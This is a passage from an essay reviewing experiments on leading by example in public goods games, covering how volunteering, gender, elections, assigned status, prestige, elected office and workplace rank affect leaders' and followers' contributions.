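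People earned an average of 23.7 points in groups led by a volunteer and 23.1 in groups whose leader was picked by the computer. But only about 57% of groups had a volunteer when leading was voluntary, and including the groups without one lowers the average to about 22.4 points. On these figures, a group does better by assigning a leader than by waiting for a volunteer. The comparison is rough because the computer picked leaders only in the middle ten rounds.

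Arbak and Villeval note, however, that Rivas and Sutter found higher contributions under voluntary leadership than under imposed leadership. Arbak and Villeval suggest this is because several people in a group could lead at once. That would avoid some of the sorting problem, since a generous person who isn't the first to volunteer can still set an example.

Paying people to lead would produce more volunteers, but they might be less suited to the role. Bruttel and colleagues cite an experiment by Cappelen and colleagues in which compensation attracted people who were less pro-social, and high compensation reduced contributions to the public good.

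### Gender as a trait that followers can see

In the Lyon rounds where players knew each other's sex, the mix of men and women in a group had no significant effect in the regressions. But Arbak and Villeval didn't design their experiment to test responses to male and female leaders. *Closing the Gender Leadership Gap* (Eckel, Gangadharan and colleagues, 2025) was designed to test them, but its leaders gave advice and made no contributions or other moves in the game, so the results bear only indirectly on leading by example.

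Each leader advised two followers, who took turns in a centipede game. At each turn, a follower could stop the game and take the larger share of the money, or pass, which increased the total. If the first follower stopped at once, they got 4 Australian dollars and the other got 1. If both kept passing, the total could grow to 37 dollars, split 28 to 9 in the competitive version and 18.50 each in the cooperative version. Leaders earned the average of the two followers' earnings plus a bonus, so they wanted both followers to keep passing. Each leader wrote one message, and the followers could tell the leader's sex from an alias such as a first name.

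Leaders' messages helped under both competitive and cooperative pay. On a scale from 1 (stop at the first chance) to 5 (never stop), they raised the average choice from 2.95 to 3.67 under competitive pay and from 3.81 to 4.52 under cooperative pay. The leader's gender made no significant difference under competitive pay, where followers averaged 3.80 with a male leader and 3.59 with a female leader. Under cooperative pay, the averages were 4.50 and 4.52.

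The followers also rated their leader's effectiveness from 1 to 7 before learning how the game had turned out:

| Pay | Men's average rating | Women's average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive | 4.40 | 3.41 |
| Cooperative | 5.00 | 5.12 |

Women's ratings were 50% higher under cooperative pay than under competitive pay. Men's and women's messages didn't differ significantly in length, tone or type of advice. Among leaders who gave the advice that maximised the group's earnings under competitive pay, men still received a rating of 4.49 and women 3.57. Male and female followers both rated women lower. Male followers also paid to change their leaders' earnings, on average adding 53 cents to men's earnings and taking 32 cents from women's.

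Eckel and colleagues explain this by the stereotype that women are fair-minded, which may lead people to blame a woman more than a man for an unequal result. In line with this, followers who called the advice selfish gave women 2.22 and men 4.00 in the competitive version, though there were few such followers.

These findings are less certain than the averages suggest. Each version had only about 50 leaders. The gap between men's and women's ratings is clear under competitive pay and absent under cooperative pay, but judging by the standard errors, the difference between those two gaps is only borderline significant. The finding that men and women were equally effective is also imprecise. Under competitive pay, the data are compatible with women being less effective than men by nearly as much as the whole benefit of having a leader.

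Followers seem to have judged women leaders more harshly than men, but taken their advice about as readily. Ratings of a leader are therefore a poor substitute for measuring what followers do. But ratings can affect who leads later, since organisations often use them to decide promotions.

Eckel and colleagues also asked everyone how much they wanted to lead, although they picked the leaders at random. On a scale of 1 to 10, men averaged 6.9 and women 5.8 under competitive pay, while men averaged 7.8 and women 6.1 under cooperative pay. About a third of the women, but only 14% of the men, explained their answer by saying they lacked the ability. The leaders who had most wanted the role affected their followers no more than the other leaders did.

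### Choosing a leader by vote

If the people who want to lead aren't always the best choice, a group could elect its leader. Bruttel and colleagues tested elections with 144 students in Potsdam, who played once in groups of four. The leader contributed first and later decided how much of the project's proceeds to keep, and the three followers split the rest equally. So the group needed someone who would contribute a lot and then share fairly.

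Each member wrote a statement about how they would lead, and the group voted after reading all four. The votes set each candidate's chances in a lottery, which gave people a reason to rank the candidates honestly. Everyone then made the decisions for both roles before learning who had won, so Bruttel and colleagues could see how each candidate would have led.

Voters preferred long statements that mentioned fairness and the gains from contributing. These statements typically named amounts, such as 100 points from everyone and a quarter of the proceeds for each person. Each extra word on either subject, relative to the other candidates, raised a candidate's standing by about 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 6.

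Voters were partly right to look for talk about fairness. About 59% of the candidates were fair, meaning that the share of the proceeds they took was no larger than their share of the contributions. With each extra word about fairness, a candidate was about 5 percentage points more likely to be fair, or 9 points if the statement contained no conditional words such as "if" or "would". But voters ignored those conditional words, which leave a candidate room to back out. They also rewarded talk about the gains from contributing, which didn't predict fair sharing. The number of words about fairness explains only about 2% of the variation in who shared fairly, so even a group that reads statements well will often pick a leader who takes too much.

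Followers paid much less attention to the statements when they decided how much to contribute. Each follower gave about half a point more for every extra point the leader contributed. The wording of the statement had no significant effect once the analysis accounted for the leader's contribution, so a good statement didn't make up for a low contribution. About 40% of the candidates planned to contribute less than everything as leader, even though a leader who controls the proceeds can recover the whole contribution and make a profit.

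## Status assigned in the laboratory and the imitation of first movers

In Potsdam, followers cared more about what a leader contributed than about what the leader had promised, but they knew little else about the leader. Outside the laboratory, people often know a leader's status. Fundraisers act as if status matters, often asking the best-known people in a community first and announcing those gifts before they ask anyone else. In *The Effect of Status on Charitable Giving*, Kumru and Vesterlund (2010) recall a donation to the New York Public Library by Brooke Astor, a famous philanthropist. Three other major gifts followed, and the *New York Times* reported that her generosity had inspired them.

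We can't tell from a story like this whether donors like Astor are useful because they give a lot or because others copy them, and the later donors may have planned to give anyway. To find out, experimenters need to control who has status, meaning a rank that the people involved recognise, whatever its basis.

### Why experimenters create a rank

Kumru and Vesterlund give several reasons not to compare leaders who already have status with leaders who don't, such as rich and poor people. Everyone has many characteristics, so an experimenter who sorts people by wealth can't be sure that followers are paying attention to wealth. People may also disagree about who outranks whom.

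A more serious problem is that people of different rank may also have different preferences. Some earlier studies found that men were more trusting and took more risks, while women were more altruistic and more likely to return a favour. Suppose an experimenter treated men as the high-status group and had them lead women. The men might give first because they are more trusting, and the women might copy them because they reciprocate more, even if status had no effect. Assigning rank arbitrarily avoids this problem because rank is then unrelated to a person's other characteristics.

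Ball, Eckel and colleagues (2001) introduced the usual procedure for assigning status in *Status in Markets*. They gave some participants high status, either through a trivia quiz or at random, and then had everyone trade. Supply and demand were compatible with a range of prices, so status could affect the price. Kumru and Vesterlund report that the high-status side took the larger share of the gains whether it was buying or selling. Oddly, status had less effect when people thought they had earned it in the quiz than when it was obviously random. Ball and colleagues argue that participants probably found the quiz, which consisted of five obscure questions about economics, unfair.

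Kumru and Vesterlund assigned status with a general-knowledge quiz. Twelve people at a time answered ten questions, such as how many members the US Senate has, after hearing that their score would determine which of two groups they joined. Only the last answer counted, which was a guess at how many millions of dollars the University of Pittsburgh had received from the National Institutes of Health. In half the sessions the six people with the largest guesses got high status, and in the other half the six with the smallest did. The high-status group had therefore not done better on the quiz, but everyone had reason to think it had.

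The experimenters then held an award ceremony. They called the six winners to the front one by one, gave each a shiny black folder with a gold star and a ribbon to wear, and asked the room to applaud. The winners sat in the front rows, with gold stars on the walls and computers around them. The other six got yellow manila folders and sat at the back.

Participants seemed to care about their assigned status. Several winners asked if they could keep their ribbons, while the others left their folders behind. But when the experimenters later asked participants to explain their decisions, only one mentioned the stars. Either status influenced them without their noticing, or they didn't like to admit that a ribbon had affected them.

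### A model of wanting to be in good company

Kumru and Vesterlund begin with the ordinary contribution game, cut down to two players who each have one unit and either keep it or give it. They then assume that people like to give to the same cause as someone of higher rank and dislike giving to the same cause as someone of lower rank. For a player i paired with a player j,

utility = 1 − gᵢ + m(gᵢ + gⱼ) + e(sⱼ − sᵢ)gᵢgⱼ

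Here g is 1 for a player who gives and 0 for one who keeps, m is the private return, s is a player's status score, and e measures how much the player cares about status, from 0 to 1. The last term is zero unless both players give. For simplicity, Kumru and Vesterlund set e at 1, so if both give, the lower-ranked player gains the gap in status, d, and the higher-ranked player loses d.

Suppose the high-status player leads and gives. A low-status follower who keeps the unit gets 1 + m, while one who copies the leader gets 2m + d. Copying is therefore better if

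d > 1 − m

A leader who expects this can get 2m − d by giving and 1 by keeping, and so gives if

d < 2m − 1

With m = 0.75, the gap has to be more than 0.25 and less than 0.5. These are the payoffs for four sizes of gap:

| Status gap (d) | Follower's payoff from keeping after a gift | Follower's payoff from copying a gift | Leader's payoff from giving | Leader's payoff from keeping | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
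| 0 | 1.75 | 1.50 | 0.75 | 1.00 | Neither gives |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 1.60 | 0.75 | 1.00 | Neither gives |
| 0.4 | 1.75 | 1.90 | 1.10 | 1.00 | Both give |
| 0.6 | 1.75 | 2.10 | 0.90 | 1.00 | Neither gives |

When the leader and the follower have equal or nearly equal status, the follower gains too little from the association to copy a leader who gives. When the gap in status is 0.6, the follower would gladly copy, but the leader doesn't want to be associated with the follower.

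If the low-status player leads and the gap is still 0.4, the high-status follower would get 1.75 by keeping and 1.10 by copying a leader who gives, so the follower keeps. The leader would then get 0.75 by giving and 1 by keeping, so neither player gives, although both would have given if the high-status player had led.

A status gap works only if 1 − m is smaller than 2m − 1, which requires m to be above two thirds. In the Nottingham experiment by Gächter, Nosenzo and colleagues, m was exactly two thirds, so on these assumptions a ceremony with gold stars would have changed nothing. This result assumes that high-status people mind the company of low-status people. If they don't, any gap above 1 − m makes the follower copy the leader, and the leader then gains by giving whenever m is above one half.

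In this model, status raises the follower response, r, from zero to one, because the low-status follower gives only if the leader does. Status makes the leader more generous only through the prospect of being copied. The model leaves out high-status people who give more out of pride or a sense of duty, although the experiment could well have included some.

### What happened when the winners went first

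The experiment had 96 participants in eight sessions of 12. Everyone played 12 rounds in the same role. Partners were anonymous and changed after every round, and no two people met more than twice. A player could keep a dollar or give it up so that both players got 75 cents (m = 0.75). The winners led in four sessions and followed in the other four.

| Average over all rounds | High-status player leads | Low-status player leads |
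|---|---|---|
| Leader gives | 55% | 33% |
| Follower gives after the leader gave | 45% | 30% |
| Follower gives after the leader kept | 6% | 5% |
| Follower gives, overall | 27% | 13% |
| Gifts per pair (maximum 2) | 0.83 | 0.46 |
| Leader's earnings over 12 rounds | $12.80 | $12.20 |
| Follower's earnings over 12 rounds | $16.10 | $14.60 |

Pairs gave about 80% more when the high-status player went first. Kumru and Vesterlund treated each session as a single observation, which is cautious but appropriate because players in the same session affect one another. Their one-sided p-value for the difference in totals is 0.0143, the lowest the test can give with four sessions on each side. It means that every session in which high-status players went first had a higher total than any of the other four.

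It would be easy to read this as proof that people copy high-status leaders, but most of the difference comes from the leaders themselves. Imagine that high-status leaders gave 55% of the time, as they did, but faced followers who responded in the way that low-status leaders' followers did. Those followers would give after 30% of gifts and 5% of refusals, so the average number of gifts per pair would be

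0.55 + 0.55 × 0.30 + 0.45 × 0.05 = 0.74

The average was 0.46 with low-status leaders and 0.83 with high-status leaders. Leaders' greater willingness to give accounts for about three quarters of this gap, including the effect of giving followers more to copy. Stronger imitation accounts for the remaining quarter, or only about 16% if we reverse the order of the calculation and change the followers first.

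The evidence for stronger imitation is also weaker than the evidence for a difference in leaders' giving, which is as clear as the difference in totals. The difference in imitation rates (45% against 30%) has a one-sided p-value of 0.079, or about 0.16 in a two-sided test. Followers also copied high-status leaders more often in the first six rounds (52% against 34%). The last six rounds can't be tested properly because in one session no low-status leader gave anything, so followers had nothing to copy.

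### Did the leaders expect followers to copy them?

This arithmetic doesn't explain why high-status leaders gave more. If they gave more because they expected followers to copy them, imitation ultimately caused most of the gap, as in the model.

The leaders' earnings are consistent with that explanation. At m = 0.75, a selfish leader gains from giving if it raises the follower's chance of giving by more than a third (33 percentage points). A gift from a high-status leader raised that chance by 39 points (from 6% to 45%), and a gift from a low-status leader raised it by 25. On average, high-status leaders gained about 4 cents by giving and low-status leaders lost about 6, so a selfish leader who knew these figures would give the dollar only if assigned high status.

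Kumru and Vesterlund conclude that leaders seem to have anticipated the followers' responses, noting that the difference in leaders' giving is already present in the first half of the experiment. But that half lasts six rounds, which gives leaders some time to learn from the replies. Kumru and Vesterlund did not ask leaders what they expected, whereas Gächter and colleagues did at Nottingham. A few cents per round is also hard to detect from at most 12 replies, most of them refusals.

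The financial explanation fits less well later in the game. In the last six rounds, a gift from a high-status leader raised the follower's chance of giving by only 31 percentage points, slightly less than the leader needed to break even. High-status leaders still gave 46% of the time. Some may not have noticed that giving no longer paid, but many may have been giving for another reason.

The comparison between followers is also limited because, when the experimenters switched the order, they changed the follower's rank as well as the leader's. High-status leaders always had low-status followers and vice versa, so the experimenters never observed how low-status followers treat a low-status leader. Perhaps people who have just watched others collect ribbons become more willing to return a favour from anyone.

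MindBlog's *low social status enhances prosocial* (2015) quotes an abstract reporting four experiments by Guinote and colleagues, in which people who experienced low status behaved more prosocially than those who experienced high status. Kumru and Vesterlund's low-status followers weren't generous in general, since they gave only 6% of the time when the leader had kept the dollar. But they could have been readier to reciprocate, in which case the leader's rank would matter less than it seems to.

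Kumru and Vesterlund compare their results with a very similar earlier experiment by Potters, Sefton and Vesterlund (2007), in which nobody had an assigned rank. Leaders in that experiment gave 27% of the time, and followers copied 33% of gifts. This is close to what happened with a low-status leader, so it seems that high status in a leader helped and low status did little harm. High-status followers copied a low-status leader about as often as unranked followers copied an unranked leader, which also suggests that the leader's low status did little to discourage them. The upper limit on the status gap in the model may therefore matter little in practice. But the comparison is between separate experiments, and it can't show whether low-status followers copied more because of their leader's rank or their own.

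Kumru and Vesterlund also reject the idea that followers copied high-status leaders because they thought them better judges of the game. One of their reasons is that followers were no more likely to copy a high-status leader's refusal than a low-status leader's, though a rate of 5 or 6% left little room for a difference.

### Who gains from the high-status leader

As the table shows, high-status participants earned $12.80 on average by leading and $14.60 by following a low-status leader. This is some evidence against Kumru and Vesterlund's expectation that high-status people would volunteer to go first because they would benefit from getting others to give. Kumru and Vesterlund note that this could change with several followers, because the leader would gain from each follower who also gave.

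Low-status people gained most from having a high-status leader. They earned $16.10 when a high-status person went first and $12.20 when they had to lead. By contrast, the high-status side took more of the gains in the market experiment by Ball and colleagues, where deferring to someone meant accepting a worse price. In this experiment, a high-status leader had to give before anyone could copy the gift.

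### A leader whom followers copy, in a group that gains nothing

Eckel, Fatas and Wilson (2010), in *Cooperation and status in organizations*, also found more imitation of high-status players, but not higher contributions overall. They put people in groups of four around one central player. The others could see what this player did, and the central player could see all of them, but the others couldn't see one another. The central player was the person with the best score on a trivia quiz in half the groups and the person with the worst score in the other half. Everyone knew how the experimenters had chosen the central player.

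*Low-status leaders are ignored* (2010), a press summary from Rice University, describes an experiment with 80 people. In each of 20 rounds, each player had 50 units and could put any number of them into a common account, with m at 0.5. Followers were more likely to imitate the central player if that person had the best score. On average, though, players contributed between 40% and 50% of their units whether or not the central player had the best score.

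Leaders with the best scores kept contributing about as much as they had at the start, and their followers did the same. Those with the worst scores gave more and more to try to raise the others' contributions, while their followers gave less and less.

As an invented example, suppose a high-status leader gives 22 units and each of three followers does the same, for a total of 88. If a low-status leader gives 40 and each follower gives 16, the total is also 88. Followers imitate the high-status leader more closely, but the group is no richer because that leader gave less.

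Wilson says in the Rice summary that followers went along with high-status leaders even though those leaders did not necessarily set a good example. He advises high-status leaders to contribute a lot, because followers will do the same. That may be right, but it goes a little beyond the experiment. These leaders chose their own contributions and kept them fairly steady, so we don't know whether followers would have matched a leader who suddenly gave everything. If followers copy both large and small contributions, a high-status leader who gives little can also hold a group back.

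In a later stage, players could pay to reduce one another's earnings. Contributions then rose a lot under low-status leaders but only slightly under high-status ones. Low-status leaders punished others, received more punishment in return, and earned significantly less than anyone else.

### Why the totals differ

Status raised the total in Pittsburgh but not in the experiment by Eckel, Fatas and Wilson, mainly because the leaders behaved differently. In Pittsburgh, high-status leaders gave much more often than low-status leaders, which accounts for about three quarters of the difference in the total. In Eckel, Fatas and Wilson's groups of four, low-status leaders increased their contributions over time while high-status leaders didn't, so the advantage high-status leaders had with their followers was not enough to put their groups ahead.

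The rules probably contributed to this. Pittsburgh players changed partners after every round and never knew who the other person was, so a low-status leader who gave a dollar had little chance of winning over that follower later. The central players seem to have stayed with the same three followers for 20 rounds and could see each of them giving less. Giving more was one of the few ways they could respond. According to the Rice summary, followers saw the leader's contribution at the end of each round, so they could copy it only in the next one. These leaders were strictly visible examples rather than first movers, and followers also had time to react to their own earnings.

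The two experiments also assigned status differently. Kumru and Vesterlund's winners had not outperformed the others, whereas the central players in Eckel, Fatas and Wilson's groups of four had scored best or worst, so they might have differed in how well they understood the game or how hard they tried. This makes it harder to attribute their contributions to status alone. With 80 people, Eckel, Fatas and Wilson had only 20 groups, or about ten under each kind of leader, so they could easily have missed a moderate difference in totals.

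Both experiments point to more imitation of high-status people, although the evidence from Pittsburgh is weak by itself. Kumru and Vesterlund also mention an experiment by Eckel and Wilson (2007), in which people were more ready to follow a visible player with high status in a coordination game, where players do best by making compatible choices. This is a less demanding test, because a player can gain by copying in such a game, while copying in a public goods game costs the follower money.

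### Status and the conduct of the person who has it

If most of the gain in Pittsburgh came from leaders giving more, we need to know whether high rank makes people more generous even when nobody can copy them.

In *Status Hierarchies and the Organization of Collective Action*, Simpson, Willer and Ridgeway (2012) build on earlier work in sociology about how groups form expectations of their members. When people work on a shared task, they expect more of a high-status member, even if the status has nothing to do with the task, and those expectations shape what everyone does. They argue that high-status people will therefore act sooner and contribute more, and that low-status people will be more eager to match them than the other way round. People can then use rank to decide who should start and how much to do, which could help a group that would otherwise wait for someone to begin.

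In *Status Characteristics and the Provision of Public Goods*, Tutić and Grehl (2018) tested the predictions about acting sooner and contributing more. In Leipzig, 176 students played in groups of four, each with two high-status members (the stars) and two others. A clock ran for up to 60 seconds, and each player lost a cent per second until two people had volunteered to pay 40 cents each. If fewer than two volunteered, everyone lost a further 40 cents at the end. Players could not see what the others were doing until the round ended, so a star could not be volunteering to set an example.

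The stars got better seats, free drinks and chocolate, but the reason for their status varied. Some students drew an envelope to determine their status and knew it was pure luck. For others, status depended on how highly they had placed themselves on a ladder of students' social standing. The experimenters told a third group that status depended on their scores in a test of analytical skill, but assigned it at random.

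When the students knew that luck determined who was a star, stars and non-stars volunteered at about the same rate. In the other two conditions, stars volunteered significantly more often, and about five seconds sooner on average in the regressions. A star's odds of volunteering in a given round were about two thirds higher than a non-star's. For a typical student, this means a probability of roughly 43% instead of 31%.

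The condition with the fake test score is the most convincing, because the stars there differed from the others only in what everyone believed about them. Drinks and better seats can't explain the result, since the lucky stars had those too and didn't volunteer more. When Tutić and Grehl included the students' ratings of their own social standing and their true test scores in the regressions, neither significantly predicted who volunteered more often.

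But players who volunteer more in this game aren't necessarily more generous. A selfish star will volunteer immediately if he believes that the other star will too and that the other two players won't. Volunteering loses him 40 cents, while refusing loses him a cent per second for a minute and then another 40 cents, or a dollar in all. The other star will also volunteer if he thinks the same way. Status can help here simply by making clear who is expected to volunteer. In a public goods game with m below 1, nobody has this kind of reason to give.

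Tutić and Grehl also report that groups did better when rank seemed meaningful. Students lost 68 cents less on average over the session, and groups found two volunteers more often, though the latter difference is only weakly significant (p = 0.088). In the regressions, the conditions did not differ significantly in overall volunteering or in speed. The evidence that status changes who volunteers is therefore stronger than the evidence that it makes groups more successful.

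*Social status and prosocial behavior* (Zheng, Schram and Song, 2023) comes closer to showing a change in generosity. Two players shared the effort needed for a joint project. One proposed how much effort each should make, and the other then decided how much each would make, though departing from the proposal was costly. They played only once. Some participants had earned their status and others had received it at random.

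High-status players were less selfish than low-status players. Those with high status who made the final decision took on relatively more of the effort. No one moved after them and there was no second round, so the hope of being copied can't explain their choice. Zheng and colleagues attribute it to a sense of responsibility that comes with high status.

Responsibility might explain why high-status leaders in Pittsburgh kept giving after it had stopped paying. But high-status followers there did not copy more gifts than people without a rank, as they should have if high rank made people more cooperative in every role. Perhaps people feel responsible when the outcome for both players depends on them, as it does for someone who goes first or has the final say. That would reconcile the two experiments, although neither tested it. It might also explain why low status made people more prosocial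 in Guinote and colleagues' four experiments, if the high-status participants there had no such role. We can't yet say that status makes people kinder in general.

### Whether the rank has to look earned

The evidence on the effect of randomly assigned status is mixed. The stars chosen by luck in the Leipzig experiment acted like everyone else, but in the market experiment by Ball and colleagues, participants who had obviously received their status at random did better than those who had supposedly earned it.

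In *Status and Economic Rent*, Clingingsmith and Sheremeta (2017) tested how participants acting as investors responded to the status of others acting as workers. Workers received a status and then performed a task, and investors saw each worker's status and past performance before deciding how much to invest. Workers with higher status attracted larger investments when their status came from performance, but not when the experimenters had assigned it at random. This suggests that people sometimes ignore a rank they know to be arbitrary, although investing isn't quite the same as copying a leader's gift, because an investor hopes to profit from the worker's ability.

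What people believe about the source of a leader's rank may matter more than its actual source. The winners in Pittsburgh and the stars with fake test scores in Leipzig had received their status arbitrarily, but the people around them thought it reflected a result. To test this for leaders, an experimenter could ask the same followers to state their reply to every possible gift from a leader whose rank was openly random, and again from one whose rank they believed was earned. This would also keep the follower's own rank constant, which the Pittsburgh experiment did not.

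## Which kind of standing is copied: prestige, office, wealth, success or force

The experimenters in Pittsburgh and Leipzig gave participants status with ribbons, stars and supposed test scores. Outside the laboratory, status usually rests on something more substantial. People have different reasons for following an admired doctor, a village president, a rich donor, a trader who has had a good year, or a man who can hurt them. They might hope to learn from the doctor, but they follow the violent man to stay out of trouble. So a result about one kind of status may not hold for another.

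### Prestige and the copying of success

Prestige is status that others grant freely because they admire a person's skill, success or conduct. Henrich and Gil-White explain it as an exchange in which followers defer to a skilled person in return for the chance to learn from them. Henrich, Chudek and Boyd apply this idea to cooperation. A learner who can't tell which habits made someone successful has reason to copy many of them, perhaps including generosity. When an admired person gives, followers will then give too, and the admired person will share in the benefits.

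Whether a leader gains by giving depends on r, the total number of extra tokens followers give for each token the leader gives. In Dannenberg's four-player game, each token given returned 0.4 tokens to every player (m = 0.4) and r was 1.2, so the leader lost 0.12 tokens on every token given. If admiration raised each follower's response from 0.4 tokens to 0.6, r would be 1.8 and the leader would gain 0.12 tokens instead. A larger audience also helps, because with 30 followers and the same m, the leader breaks even if each follower gives just 0.05 tokens more. We would therefore expect prestigious people to be more generous as well as more widely copied.

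Watson, Morgan and colleagues (2021), in *Social Learning Strategies and Cooperative Behaviour*, note that in theoretical models, copying prestigious people sustains cooperation in more situations than other kinds of copying do. However, people might prefer to copy whoever earns the most. This harms cooperation in a contribution game, because the player who gives least earns the most. Suppose four players have 10 points each and contribute 10, 6, 6 and 2 to a pot that is doubled and split equally. Everyone gets 12 points back, so the most generous player ends the round with 12 and the least generous with 20. Players who copy the top earner will give less in the next round.

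Watson and colleagues compared these two kinds of copying with a third, following the majority. They recruited 286 people online, most of whom played in groups of four, for six rounds with 10 points per round and a pot that doubled (so m was 0.5 in a full group). Before the game, everyone took a ten-question quiz about how social groups work. The winner received public congratulations and had stars around their ID for the rest of the session. In some groups, players learned only their own earnings. In the other groups, which had 129 players in total, they saw a table after each round with everyone's contribution and total score, the group's average contribution, and a label on the top earner. These players could therefore copy the quiz winner, the top earner or the average.

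The researchers fitted eight statistical models, one for each combination of copying the top earner, the quiz winner and the average, including no copying. They estimated how well each model would predict new data and expressed the results as weights that add up to one. The model with copying of both the top earner and the quiz winner got 0.34, and the model with copying of only the top earner got 0.27. The model with copying of only the quiz winner and the model with no copying each got 0.14. The four models that included copying the average got a combined 0.10.

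Watson and colleagues conclude that models in which players copy high earners fitted contributions better than models in which they copy prestigious players or the majority. The ranking is fair, but the effects are very small. The best model fitted better than the model without copying by only 1.7 points on the scale they used, with a standard error of 3.3. Only 28% of those who answered said they had used the information about other players. When the researchers simulated longer games, copying barely changed the average contribution, which depended mostly on how inclined people already were to give.

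This isn't a strong test of Henrich, Chudek and Boyd's argument. The winner of a ten-question quiz may not have seemed prestigious, as Watson and colleagues acknowledge, and no players mentioned the winner when they explained their decisions in their own words. Players could also see exactly who was earning the most, and prestige should be most useful as a guide when people can't see that.

Nobody contributed first in this game either, and players saw the quiz winner's contribution only after the round, in a table with everyone else's. In the Pittsburgh experiment, quiz winners did contribute first and followers copied them somewhat more often, though Kumru and Vesterlund doubted that followers considered the winners better judges of the game. A fairer test would hide everyone's earnings and have someone the followers already admired contribute first.

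Generosity in a contribution game can weaken the influence of leaders whose prestige comes from success. Generous leaders visibly earn less than the people who free ride on them, so anyone who admired them for doing well has a reason to copy someone else.

### Elected presidents in rural Bolivia

An office is a formal position with recognised duties, whoever holds it. Jack and Recalde studied the effect of office in 52 small communities in rural Bolivia (*Local leadership and the voluntary provision of public goods*, 2013). Each community elects a president at a public meeting. The president requests money from the municipal government, deals with outsiders and organises collective work. According to local accounts, presidents don't seek the job and find it a burden, so probably few of them gave in the experiment to win votes.

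The researchers invited villagers to a meeting, where 580 people each earned 35 bolivianos for answering a survey. With the 10 they got for attending, this came to a day's farm wage. They then sat in groups of four to six and could give any part of the money towards environmental books for the local school, at 10 bolivianos a book. In some groups everyone gave privately. In the rest, either the president or a villager picked at random gave first and announced the amount, and then the others gave privately. The others knew that nobody, including the president, would find out what they gave, so fear of punishment can't explain their gifts.

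Each community used two of the three arrangements at the same time, so Jack and Recalde could compare groups from the same village. The table adds their estimated effects to the averages for groups in which everyone gave privately.

| | Everyone gives privately | Random villager goes first | President goes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group's total gift (bolivianos) | 43 | 42 | 52 |
| Leader's own gift (bolivianos) | – | 9.4 | 13.8 |
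| Followers giving at least 10 after a leader's gift of 10 or more | – | 50% | 53% |
| Followers giving at least 10 after a smaller leader's gift | – | 29% | 19% |

When people gave privately, without a leader, they gave an average of 7.8 bolivianos, and 38% gave at least 10. When the president went first, the group's total was 9.1 bolivianos higher, an increase of about a fifth and nearly enough for one extra book. This increase is only weakly significant (standard error 4.9). The total didn't change when a random villager went first, and the difference between presidents and random villagers is statistically clearer (p = 0.034).

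Most of the gain seems to have come from the presidents' own gifts. When they led, they gave about 6 bolivianos more than the average person gave in private, roughly two thirds of the increase in the group's total. Presidents who gave privately were no more generous than their neighbours, so leading seems to have made them give more. But only eight presidents gave privately, and the difference between what presidents and random villagers gave as leaders is only weakly significant (p = 0.098). The experiment also doesn't show whether presidents gave more out of duty, because they hoped others would follow or because they cared about their reputation.

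We can't be confident that villagers imitated a president more than they would have imitated a neighbour who gave the same amount. After a president gave at least 10 bolivianos, 53% of followers did so too, compared with 19% after a president gave less, a gap of 34 percentage points. When a random villager led, the gap was 21 points, but the two gaps are not significantly different (p = 0.41).

Jack and Recalde also estimated that when the president gave one boliviano more, each follower's gift changed by roughly zero bolivianos (−0.02, with a standard error of 0.08). With four or five followers, r would then also be near zero, and even the top of its likely range is only about two thirds. Followers may have moved toward 10 bolivianos, with more of them reaching that amount but fewer going far beyond it. If so, the president's example changed which amount seemed normal without raising much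 extra money.

Leaders also chose their own gifts. If a president gave more in a group of generous neighbours, those neighbours might have given just as much without the example. Jack and Recalde considered fixing the leaders' gifts, but they would have had to tell the followers, who might have responded differently to a gift that the leader hadn't chosen.

### Whether the gift carried information about the books

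Villagers may have followed their president's gift because they thought the president knew whether the books were any good. Economists call this signalling: people take a large gift from someone who knows a project's quality as evidence that the project is worth supporting. If so, the villagers weren't returning a kindness or deferring to rank.

Jack and Recalde tested for signalling by letting half the participants, always including the leader, look through the books beforehand. If a leader's gift worked only as a signal, it should have influenced mainly the people who hadn't seen the books.

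The results for randomly chosen villagers who gave at least 10 bolivianos came close to that pattern. Their example raised the share of followers giving at least 10 by 18 percentage points among those who hadn't seen the books and by 6 points among those who had. The difference between the two effects isn't significant for this measure (p = 0.18), but it nearly is in another version of the analysis (p = 0.052). A large gift from a president had about the same effect on both groups, raising the share by 14 points among followers who hadn't seen the books and 19 among those who had. Presidents therefore seem to influence people other than by showing that the books are good.

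However, followers who had looked through the books may still have thought that the president knew something they didn't, such as whether the school would use them. Jack and Recalde accept that such a signal could explain the whole result. The followers who hadn't seen the books also didn't know that the leader had seen them, so they had less reason to think the gift was based on knowledge of them.

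Small gifts fit the signalling theory less well. When a randomly chosen villager gave less than 10 bolivianos, the share of followers giving at least 10 fell by 23 percentage points among those who had seen the books but didn't fall among those who hadn't, which is the reverse of what the theory predicts. Jack and Recalde suggest that followers may have been conforming or returning the leader's lack of generosity.

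### The office and the person who holds it

Presidents are also more likely than their neighbours to be men, and on average they are wealthier, better educated and more involved in community affairs. The villagers may have been responding to those characteristics rather than to the office.

Jack and Recalde scored every leader on resemblance to a typical president. Randomly chosen villagers with higher scores tended to give more when they led, and their followers' gifts tended to be closer to the leader's. These patterns suggest that communities elect people who would be influential anyway, but neither is statistically significant (p = 0.102 for the followers), and the experiment had only about 35 leaders of each kind. A better test would follow the same people before and after they took office.

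### Superiors at work

A boss also holds an office, but employees don't usually elect their boss. Zhang and Xie (2019), in *Hierarchy Leadership and Social Distance in Charitable Giving*, ran a field experiment inside an organisation. Employees learned what an earlier donor had given and whether that person was a superior, a peer or a stranger. They gave more when a superior or a peer had given more, but the size of a stranger's gift had no significant effect. Yet employees who followed a superior gave less on average than those who followed someone else.

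A superior can therefore be a poor choice to go first even if followers give more when the superior gives more. In an invented example, employees give 10 plus half of what a peer gave, but only 2 plus half of what a superior gave. If the leader gives 20, each follower gives 20 after a peer and 12 after a superior. An extra unit from either leader raises each follower's gift by half a unit, but the group with the peer collects more.

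Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Workplace fundraising*, similarly found in seven experiments that employees gave less after learning about a superior's donation than after learning about a coworker's. The fourth experiment, with 286 people, tested a direct superior, a higher-level superior and a superior from another department, and all three led to smaller gifts than a coworker did. A superior from another department usually has little power over an employee, so resentment of pressure from one's own boss is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

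Jiang and colleagues argue that a superior's gift lowers employees' donations because employees feel worse off than the superior in position, salary and career prospects. Their estimates only partly support this, since the feeling accounts for less than a fifth of the effect. Compared with a coworker's gift, a direct superior's gift lowered donations by about 4 (presumably yuan) through this feeling and by about 25 for other reasons. For a higher-level superior, the figures were about 5 and 35. The questionnaires may not fully capture the feeling, or employees may have other reasons for giving less.

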